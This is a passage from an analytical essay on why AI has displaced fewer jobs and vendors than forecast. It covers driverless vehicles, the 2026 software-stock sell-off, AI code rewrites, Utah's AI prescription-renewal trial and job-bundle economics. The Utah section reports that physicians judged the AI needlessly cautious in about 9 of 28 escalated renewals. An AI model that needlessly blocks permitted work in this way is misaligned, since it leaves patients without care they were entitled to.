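The number of drivers rose because demand grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points to online shopping as a source of demand for delivery drivers, and to ride-hailing for taxi drivers. Growing demand partly explains why the early forecasts failed for radiologists, but it does not explain why they failed for drivers. Driverless vehicles have taken over so little work that there were almost no job losses for growth to offset.

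For trucks, most of the delay came from the technology. Texas law allowed driverless trucks from 2017 and for years required no special permit, but Aurora did not start regular driverless runs between Dallas and Houston until 2025. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects. Gittleman and Monaco used the plans of Starsky Robotics and Waymo as a guide to how companies would automate trucking. Starsky closed in 2020, and Waymo set its truck programme aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

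Permission and responsibility have caused shorter delays in trucking. A few weeks after its first driverless runs, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said its system did not need one. Federal rules also require a driver who stops at the roadside to put out warning triangles, which a truck with nobody on board cannot do. In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in late 2024 and then agreed in October 2025, so it took nearly three years to resolve a small duty that few forecasters would have listed.

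Regulation had a larger effect in California, which for years barred driverless trucks of more than about 10,000 pounds while Texas allowed them. The ban caused little delay up to 2025, because the trucks were not ready in Texas either. Any delay it caused after that would be a fairer measure of how much the need for permission slows deployment.

Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and California allowed it to charge for them throughout San Francisco in August 2023. The need for permission can therefore explain at most about three years of the delay in San Francisco, and probably less, because its streets are harder to drive on than Phoenix's. As with Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions, the company needed the state's consent before it could serve customers at all.

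A better driving system would now speed up Waymo's expansion less than it would have in 2018, although nobody has measured by how much. Waymo's cars already crashed less often than human drivers in the data up to 2024, but it still serves only 15 cities. Paoletto notes that it prepares for each new city with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. It also needs cars, depots and local staff before it can open.

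The freeway ban is harder to classify, but the underlying obstacle is mostly technical. The state acted because the cars kept making a particular mistake, and it has said what would end the restriction. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to. The ban still looks partly like the effect of a function that task counts omit, because the software was the same on 10 and 12 November and only the permission changed. The regulator's part was to decide that the mistake was serious enough to stop the service.

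Reassigning the driver's duties has taken about fifteen years so far. Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, Texas named the system's owner as the operator in 2017, and California had no way to cite a car without a driver until 2026. Most of this happened while engineers were still trying to make the cars work, so it added little delay. If a technology became reliable within two or three years, there would be much less time to make the same changes, and the missing rules would hold it back more visibly.

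## Software companies and the 2026 prediction that AI would replace them

In early 2026, investors began to fear that customers would stop paying for business software if AI could write it. This forecast closely resembled the earlier ones about jobs. Most business software vendors now sell subscriptions, known as software as a service (SaaS). The vendor runs the program on its own servers and usually charges for each employee who uses it, or each "seat". Salesforce, one of the largest vendors, is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a company's customers and prospective deals.

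### The sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released a set of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work. They let customers adapt the assistant to fields such as law, finance or marketing, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). The plug-ins were technically simple; the trading-education site Babypips describes them as text files of AI prompts in a public folder. But investors had watched AI change programming over the previous year, and an analyst quoted in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) expected sales, marketing or finance software to be next after legal software.

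Shares fell sharply on Tuesday 3 February. The most quoted loss for that day, $285 billion, covers software, financial services and asset management together, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Edge Singapore, though Babypips and others attributed all of it to software companies. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that the companies in the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $830 billion in six trading sessions, despite the larger number in the headline. Ford and Reinicke put the loss at almost $1 trillion over seven days for the companies in a software fund. "A trillion dollars in a week" is therefore slightly too high for software companies on either measure.

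The plug-ins also explain less of the fall than the headlines implied. The six losing sessions began on 28 January, two days before the release, when the index was already about 15 percent below its October peak. It fell nearly 13 percent over those sessions, including nearly 4 percent on the Tuesday and 0.7 percent on the Wednesday, so about two-thirds of the drop came before Tuesday's widely reported fall. It kept falling until April, when it was more than 26 percent below its late January level, as Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*.

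Investors sold for several reasons. Companies might use AI to build their own applications more cheaply than they could rent them. The AI companies might sell finished business tools themselves, much as Amazon started with books and moved into the rest of retail. And if AI agents let a company manage with fewer employees, it would need fewer user licenses even if it kept the software.

Mark Murphy, then head of US enterprise software research at JPMorgan, told Reuters that it was an illogical leap to expect a plug-in to replace every layer of a company's critical software. By August he was Salesforce's head of investor relations. Talley Leger, a strategist, thought that better AI tools should help software companies, because they could write new products at lower cost and earn more on each sale. Cheaper code benefits vendors as well as their customers. The fear that customers would build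 their own software rests on the assumption that code is most of what they pay for.

### What a subscription includes besides code

Suppose a wholesaler pays $150 a month for each of its 50 salespeople to use a CRM program, or $90,000 a year. An employee uses AI to write a working replacement in a weekend.

The wholesaler now has to keep it working. Most programs rely on components that other people wrote, and somebody has to replace any that turn out to be unsafe. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component in a vast number of business programs, and companies had to find and repair the affected systems within days. Someone at the wholesaler must also remove the accounts of people who leave, make backups, and update the program whenever the e-mail or accounting system it connects to changes. A service promised to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down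 for less than nine hours a year, which is hard to achieve if the only person who understands it is on holiday.

Large customers often ask for evidence that a supplier handles data safely. Vendors usually show them a certificate or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes the vendor's security controls and gives an opinion on them. A wholesaler with its own program could pay for an audit of it, but a vendor can spread the cost of one audit, along with security fixes and support, over thousands of customers.

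If upkeep took half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the wholesaler would spend $100,000 to save $90,000, even if the program cost almost nothing to write. If AI cut the upkeep to a tenth of the engineer's time, the wholesaler would spend $20,000 and come out $70,000 ahead. So the choice depends much more on how AI changes the cost of maintaining the program than on how it changes the cost of writing it. Company size also matters. A firm with five salespeople would pay only $9,000 for the subscription, so it would lose money on its own program in either case.

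The argument is weaker for very large customers. On its August 2026 earnings call, Salesforce (2026) mentioned a Swiss customer that spends about $100 million a year on its products. That would pay for 500 engineers at $200,000 each, and the customer could have hired them long before AI. It may have stayed because moving two decades of records and procedures is risky, or because it doesn't want to run a software business. Cheaper code does not remove either reason, though AI may make the move easier.

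The same call included David Friedberg, who runs Ohalo, a plant-breeding company. He had spent months adapting another vendor's CRM program to the company's needs, then used AI to write a replacement over a weekend. After he saw how much work maintenance, user accounts and security would take, Ohalo bought Salesforce instead. One employee set it up in under a month with the help of AI coding tools.

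Friedberg's praise is weak evidence, because he is a friend of Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and the company chose him as its guest. But he also said that Ohalo has dropped all its industry-specific software and now makes its own, because a company gains no advantage from working exactly as its competitors do. He still expects AI to do serious damage to vendors of such software. Having to maintain these programs itself did not stop Ohalo from dropping the vendors.

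### What vendors promise to pay

Being able to sue a software vendor gives customers less protection than it may seem to. Salesforce's standard contract, the Main Services Agreement, has long limited the company's liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous twelve months, and it excludes lost profits and the cost of interrupted business. Salesforce promises that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes. If it does not, and Salesforce fails to correct the problem, the customer's remedy is to cancel and get back the fees paid in advance. Salesforce also promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available rather than a fixed percentage of uptime, though large customers can negotiate better terms.

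If the wholesaler had bought from Salesforce on these terms and a failure cost it $2 million, it could recover at most about $90,000. It would have to cover the rest itself or claim on its own insurance. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have set a similar twelve-month limit, so a customer would gain little protection by choosing an older software company over an AI company.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers answered that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions, less than 2 percent of Delta's figure. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which can sometimes overcome a contractual limit.

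A vendor that pays little in damages might still lose its customers' trust, and therefore their renewals. But CrowdStrike reported after the failure that it was keeping about 97 percent of its subscription revenue, almost as much as before, and Jose lists it among the security companies whose shares at least doubled in 2026. The penalty for the failure was small, perhaps because customers judged that one bad update did not make CrowdStrike a worse supplier than its competitors, or perhaps because they found it too difficult to switch.

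When software fails, the vendor mainly provides people to repair it, and they have a strong reason to hurry because every other customer has the same problem. The customer still has to answer to its own clients and regulators for what happened to their data. Vendors carry much less of the risk than people suggest when they say customers pay them to take responsibility, and liability explains little of why companies keep their subscriptions.

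### Renewals, seats and revenue since February

At the time of the sell-off, Ford and Reinicke noted that neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow, another large vendor, had told investors it was losing customers to AI. In August Salesforce reported that the number of seats for its sales, service and Slack workplace messaging products had grown over the year. Attrition, the share of revenue lost when customers leave or cut back, was near its lowest level ever. Before the sell-off it had been around 8 percent, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Salesforce also said that customers were signing longer contracts and that bookings of its more expensive bundles had more than doubled in a quarter.

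In the quarter to July 2026, Salesforce's revenue was 11 percent higher than a year earlier, but $456 million of it came from Informatica, a data company it had bought in the meantime. The investment site INDmoney calculated that revenue grew by only about 6.4 percent without Informatica. Growth in the same quarter a year earlier was about 10 percent. Salesforce's growth had been slowing for several years before the plug-ins appeared, though, so the slowdown is not clear evidence that AI was taking its customers.

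In the following quarter revenue rose 13 percent to $11.63 billion, including $470 million from Informatica, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, growth was between 8 and 9 percent, partly from newer acquisitions. Salesforce then forecast growth of 8 to 10 percent for the current quarter, and its shares fell by more than 10 percent, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Growth is expected to slow partly because Informatica joined the company in November 2025 and is therefore already in most of the quarter used for comparison.

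Salesforce's AI products are growing quickly from a small base. Agentforce, its system of AI agents, reached annual recurring revenue of $1.5 billion, about 3 percent of the company's expected revenue for the year. INDmoney points out that Salesforce widened the definition of that figure during the quarter, and that only hundreds of customers were using the agents consistently. It also warns about the headline profit for the July quarter, which included a $2.6 billion gain on investments, mostly from Salesforce's stake in Anthropic, whose plug-ins had set off the sell-off.

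Investors have largely changed their minds. On 6 October the software index reached its highest level since November 2025, and analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 20.6 percent in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8 percent at the end of March. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) uses investors' nickname for the sell-off and calls it a misguided panic. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and the same investors expected the opposite in April, so the recovery adds little to the evidence from customers' own decisions.

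Some companies have replaced their vendors. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that it had stopped using Salesforce, and many people took this as proof that AI could replace such software. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later explained that Klarna had gathered its data into an internal system and moved some functions to other vendors, rather than putting its records into a language model. He doubted that many companies would do the same.

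Salesforce says that nine of the top ten AI companies use both its products and Slack, and that their spending with it has risen 435 percent in a year. These companies should find it easiest to write their own software, so a lack of programming ability is unlikely to explain their choice. Some of them also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Salesforce, which sells their models inside its products.

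Ten months is a short test because Salesforce's contracts usually run for one to three years. If every contract lasted three years and renewal dates were spread evenly, only about 28 percent of customers would have had to decide whether to renew between February and early December. The longer contracts that Salesforce reports are a sign of confidence, but they also delay when customers can leave. Salesforce is also not typical of the industry, since Friedberg expects the damage to fall mainly on smaller vendors of industry-specific programs.

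A customer could also keep the vendor but pay it less. In August Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which lets employees work with Salesforce's data from inside Claude, and in December Salesforce added a similar plug-in for ChatGPT. INDmoney argues that this protects Salesforce's role as keeper of the records, permissions and rules but gives the company that owns the interface more power over prices. An employee who never opens Salesforce may not need a full seat. S&P Global (2026) reports that Salesforce is expanding charges for usage and for results, although it still spreads more than 95 percent of its revenue evenly over the length of a contract. Software companies could keep their functions but stop selling seats, just as banks closed many branches but kept most of the functions those branches had performed.

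A software vendor's survival does not protect its employees' jobs. Support is part of what customers pay for, and Salesforce says its AI help agent has handled more than five million conversations and resolved 64 percent of them without a person. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people.

### Large programs that AI has rewritten

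Two projects in 2026 give the best reason to think AI will also make maintenance much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, to a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The code-hosting company GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer, with a team behind him, did most of the work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, he put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

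Rewriting an old program in a newer language is one of the most expensive kinds of maintenance, and companies often put it off for decades. Both projects moved to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind serious security flaws. If the new code has fewer such flaws, the rewrite will also reduce later maintenance. Google found that memory errors fell from 76 percent of security flaws in Android in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as engineers wrote more of the new code in safer languages.

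A rewrite suits AI unusually well because the old program precisely describes what the new one should do. Engineers can run the same tests on both and compare the results. In ordinary maintenance they often have no such reference. When a tax rule changes or a customer wants a new report, someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can check whether it does it. Such changes are a large part of the work. Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed 487 data-processing departments for a book published in 1980 and found that the departments spent about half their staff time on maintenance, with much more of that time going to improvements users had asked for than to correcting errors.

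The speed of the Bun project shows how much engineers depend on tests. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 1,300 hours, or about 33 working weeks, to read 535,000 lines. One engineer could not have done this in 11 days. Tests catch the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so others may appear only after months of use.

Both projects finished too recently to show what the new programs will cost to maintain over five or ten years. It would help to know how many faults users report compared with the old versions, how much a typical change costs, and whether engineers who did not write the code can repair it when the AI fails. The companies involved also have an interest in the result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells the Copilot agent it rebuilt.

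In both rewrites, the organisation already owned the program and had engineers who understood it. The rewrites are good evidence that a software company can maintain its product with fewer people. Even if the new code proves cheap to maintain, they are weaker evidence that a wholesaler or a plant breeder can manage without a software company, because such a customer would still need someone to decide what to change, notice when the program fails and answer calls about it at night.

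AI may also increase maintenance work. Jose attributes the rise in security companies' shares to heavy spending on protection as AI spreads. If companies write many more programs because writing them is cheap, each will need updates, and total upkeep could grow even if AI makes every repair cheaper.

Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, one of the investors Jose quotes, expects the real test for software companies to come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to them. By then, more of the contracts customers signed before the sell-off will have come up for renewal, and the rewritten programs will have been in use for about a year.

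## Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions

Software vendors can leave most of the risk of failure with their customers. A company that wants AI to renew prescriptions has less freedom, because US states reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, whom a state can discipline and a patient can sue. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began offering AI renewals to patients in Utah under an agreement with the state. The agreement had to settle who would check the AI's decisions, whose name would go on each prescription and who would pay for a mistake.

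A renewal gives a patient more of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Renewals make up about 80 percent of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic argues that many patients stop taking their medicine because renewing it is too much trouble. It told the state that all but five Utah counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

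### The agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025, for 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the contract, but Utah did not change its law on prescribing. Other laws still apply, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

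A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and a chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the patient to a Doctronic physician. The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed two.

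Physicians check the AI's renewals less and less as the trial goes on:

- **Before the pharmacy receives the renewal.** Physicians had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. The state later changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs.
- **Afterwards, in every case.** For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it later.
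- **Afterwards, in a sample.** From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The change to the threshold could raise the number of renewals that physicians must approve in advance from 250 to 2,250, if the groups the state means are the nine drug classes in the contract.

A state can waive only its own rules. Medical software may also need the FDA's permission, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for it. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the FDA did intervene, Utah's promise would not protect the company.

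### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a physician.

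The first physician to review the 72 recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them, or about 66, and wanted more information on the rest, such as a recent laboratory result. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting a case as agreement if either physician approved gives 97 percent. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned. The 91 percent is therefore the better estimate of how often a single physician would have signed.

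Physicians agreed that about 19 of the 28 requests the AI escalated needed a physician, and they thought it had been too cautious with the other 9.

Both agreement rates are also limited because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about an important symptom, the reviewer might not have known about it either. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health, which runs a separate renewal trial, must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Both of Doctronic's rates fall below the first target. Doctronic's own contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no numerical target.

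Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and does not give its size. Even with 250 recommended renewals, the 91 percent would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Rare harm is much harder to rule out. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 83. After 1,250 renewals without serious harm, it could still be about 1 in 400, which would mean many people harmed in a busy service.

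After about three months, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. When the AI and Doctronic's physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

If the rates stayed the same when the trial reached the sampling stage, physicians would still handle the 28 of every 100 requests that the AI passed on and review up to 10 percent of the other 72, or about 35 in all. If the AI stopped passing on the 9 needless cases, the total would fall to about 27, of which about 8 would be checks on the AI and the rest would be requests that need a physician's judgement. Most of the remaining work would therefore be ordinary medical tasks that a forecaster could count.

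So far the system has saved physicians little work, because they have had to approve every renewal. In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first stage seven months into the partnership. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which already covers trials approved that autumn, still lists Doctronic's trial among its prescription pilots. The office says that continuing beyond October would need a new decision, but the page doesn't record one.

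In the autumn, Utah approved three more health trials with other companies. These could eventually let AI provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician must approve them in advance for the first 100 patients and review them daily for the next 500 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

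### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override safety.

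The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials answered that a physician was approving every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care, and that the AI had to ask about the things the board had listed. They denied any financial interest in the company and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. Their response did not answer the main objection, since the trial is meant to reach a stage where physicians review only a sample of renewals.

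The criticism still changed the trial. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients on those three drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. Flecainide has since come off the list, and a working group of the board now reviews new proposals before the state approves them.

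### When a signature protects patients

A physician's signature on a renewal protects the patient if the physician reviews information that could change the decision. In its May memo, the office argues that many ordinary renewals get little attention. A covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a standard that several of the ways patients already get refills do not meet.

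According to the same memo, the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. But around 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and their realistic alternative to an AI renewal may be no renewal. As a compromise, the office requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, but allows it to serve those who decline.

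Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing rules mainly restrict entry to an occupation and so raise its members' pay. The best evidence for a case like Utah's comes from earlier disputes over which humans may prescribe. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, compared US states with different limits on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Stricter limits went with higher pay for physicians and raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 percent. It found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

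Other evidence favours the physicians. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied emergency departments run by the US veterans' health service, where nurse practitioners can treat patients without a physician's supervision. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed longer and had more preventable hospital admissions than similar patients treated by physicians. Emergency care demands much more judgement than renewing a blood pressure pill, so both findings can be right.

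Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the Utah board's letter, and Doctronic wants to automate work done by both professions. Their argument therefore deserves close scrutiny, but the signers have little financial reason to object to automated renewals, because practices often earn no fee for renewing prescriptions and Utah is short of doctors. The proposal to remove flecainide also suggests that the objections had a medical basis. Doctronic has a larger financial stake than the signers, and its own physicians supplied the agreement rates.

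A good test would compare patients whose renewals a physician approved with similar patients whose renewals only the AI approved, counting hospital admissions and missed doses in both groups. The contract does not require this. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that a single physician's approval adds little to the AI's decision when both work from the same information. It doesn't show whether a physician who knew the patient would have asked for something else.

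Once physicians review only a sample of renewals, the signature will mean less. The office promises in its FAQ that a licensed physician's name will be on every prescription, so that each order has an "accountable practitioner". But under the contract, the licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. If no physician read a renewal, the patient could still sue, but the main sanction left to the state would be to end the company's agreement.

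Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI should have to qualify for a licence, much as doctors do. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Utah's slides include a similar idea, with a supervised "digital residency" before the AI works alone. A state could then suspend the software itself, as California suspended Waymo's permission to drive on freeways.

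### Who pays when the AI is wrong

In its public terms of service, Doctronic originally said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected in its May memo because an AI that issues prescriptions exercises the kind of judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims. It wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals. It now tells the public that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm, and that patients keep all their usual legal remedies.

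The office also requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or to insure themselves. Doctronic said when the trial began that it had a policy covering its AI, although the contract it signed in October 2025 contains no insurance clause. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a small company may be unable to pay a large claim.

Insurers elsewhere in medicine have excluded diagnoses that AI makes alone. New systems are hard to cover because insurers cannot yet tell how often a new system will make serious errors. Suppose a serious error leads to a $500,000 claim. The expected cost is 50 cents per renewal if one renewal in a million goes wrong this way, but $50 if one in 10,000 does. An insurer would need far more than 1,250 trouble-free renewals to tell these rates apart. The state can help by limiting the trial to drugs that rarely cause severe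 harm.

The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR gives clinics an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses. This makes sense because a nurse in a primary care office takes the photographs, and nobody there has the training to check the diagnosis. The company is responsible for the reading, and the clinic remains responsible for what it controls, such as using the system on the right patients and referring those with positive results to a specialist. In 2019, the American Medical Association similarly called on developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for its failures.

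Doctronic's contract also includes an indemnity, but it protects the state's AI office and licensing division against claims arising from the trial. Patients deal with the company directly and would have to bring their own claims. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract was unclear about the company's responsibility if prescribing errors injured patients.

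A Canadian case from 2024 shows how ordinary law can assign responsibility without a special agreement. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

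The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Such decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning was conventional, since companies are already responsible for wrong information that their employees carelessly give to customers.

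The ruling let Air Canada keep using a chatbot, without a person in the conversation, as long as the airline paid for the chatbot's mistakes. A refund put Moffatt in roughly the position the chatbot had promised. Money cannot do the same for a patient who has a stroke after the AI renews the wrong drug, which is a reason to require checks before a prescription goes out. When it chooses trials, Utah's office similarly asks for stronger evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

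## Economic models that treat a job as a bundle

Utah's trial separates prescription renewals from the rest of a physician's work, and the medical board objected largely because it thought the task could not safely stand alone. Several economists have built models in which the cost of separating a task from the rest of a job determines how AI affects that job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong start from the point that employers pay for jobs rather than single tasks. Their book *Messy Jobs*, also from 2026, makes the same case for general readers.

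### Assisting a worker or taking over a task

The model describes an occupation with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep the job whole and give the worker AI as a tool, or have AI do that task alone and pay a person only for the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes the task and leaves a narrower job. If separating them costs a lot, the job is a strong bundle, and AI makes the worker better at it without replacing anyone.

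Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that Garicano's favourite example is a bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances well, but the research feeds directly into the meeting with the client, so Garicano thinks the bank cannot simply assign the research to someone else.

Suppose the manager earns $50 an hour and spends four hours on research and four hours on meetings for each client, at a cost of $400. An AI tool that halves the research time lowers the cost to $300. If AI did the research alone for $20, the cost would be $220, plus whatever the bank loses because the manager did not do the research. The bank gains by separating the tasks only if that loss is less than $80. In general, separation pays if

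*k* < *w* × *a* × *h* − *r*

where *k* is the separation cost, *w* the hourly wage, *h* the hours the task used to take, *a* the fraction of those hours that remains when the worker uses AI as a tool, and *r* the price of having AI do the task alone. With the bank's figures, 50 × ½ × 4 − 20 = 80. Better tools therefore help to keep the job whole, because they lower *a*, while cheaper autonomous systems lower *r* and help to break it up. An exposure score includes neither *k* nor *r*.

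If the manager could catch up on the research with 48 minutes of reading, the separation cost would be $40 and the bank would separate the tasks. Each client would then take 4.8 hours of human work, compared with 6 if the job stayed whole and 8 before AI. Keeping total hours unchanged would require two-thirds more clients after separation, but only a third more if the job stayed whole. Garicano and colleagues likewise find that separation eliminates jobs in the usual way only when demand is inelastic enough, meaning customers buy little more as the price falls.

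Splitting up a job can also hurt the workers who stay. Owens reports that productivity rises most when jobs break apart, but that people who used to do both tasks then crowd into the one that remains, and its pay falls. If AI has taken the part that required expertise, more people can do the rest, and pay may fall further.

A job with many unpredictable duties is not necessarily safe from automation. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, summarises a talk in which Garicano said that kiosks may replace shop greeters and receptionists because the work demands little thought, even though every visitor wants something different. The theory therefore needs a measure of how difficult a job is, as well as of the cost of separating its tasks.

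### Three sources of separation cost

In *The task is not the job*, a post on his blog Silicon Continent, Garicano describes unpredictable demand as one source of a bundle's strength. If a firm cannot tell in advance which tasks a customer will need, it cannot send each task to the right worker or machine. Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years but still needed people to notice what customers were not saying and to avoid conversations that would end up on social media. A senior manager thought that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much. However, Salesforce's AI help agent resolves most of its conversations without a person. The unpredictability of customers seems to vary a good deal, even within one occupation.

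Tasks also belong together if doing one makes a worker better at another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better. But many radiologists now read scans remotely for patients they never meet. Hospitals evidently accept any resulting loss of accuracy, so they must judge that the benefit of speaking with the patient is not worth much more than the savings from remote reading.

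The third source is blame that cannot be divided. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, any error may not be clearly the mistake of either, and clients and regulators want to know whom to hold responsible. This is the part of the theory closest to accountability and liability. The other two sources, unpredictable demand and spillovers, have little to do with legal standing, so a strong bundle is not by itself evidence that accountability protects a job.

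### Travel agents

Travel agents are Garicano's main example of a weak bundle. He cites an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that US travel agent employment is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. Searching for flights, comparing hotel rates and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the agent, and customers began doing them online. The remaining agents moved upmarket, charging planning fees and joining luxury consortia, groups of agencies that can offer upgrades and personalised itineraries. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation replaced the weak part of the job and agents kept the strong part.

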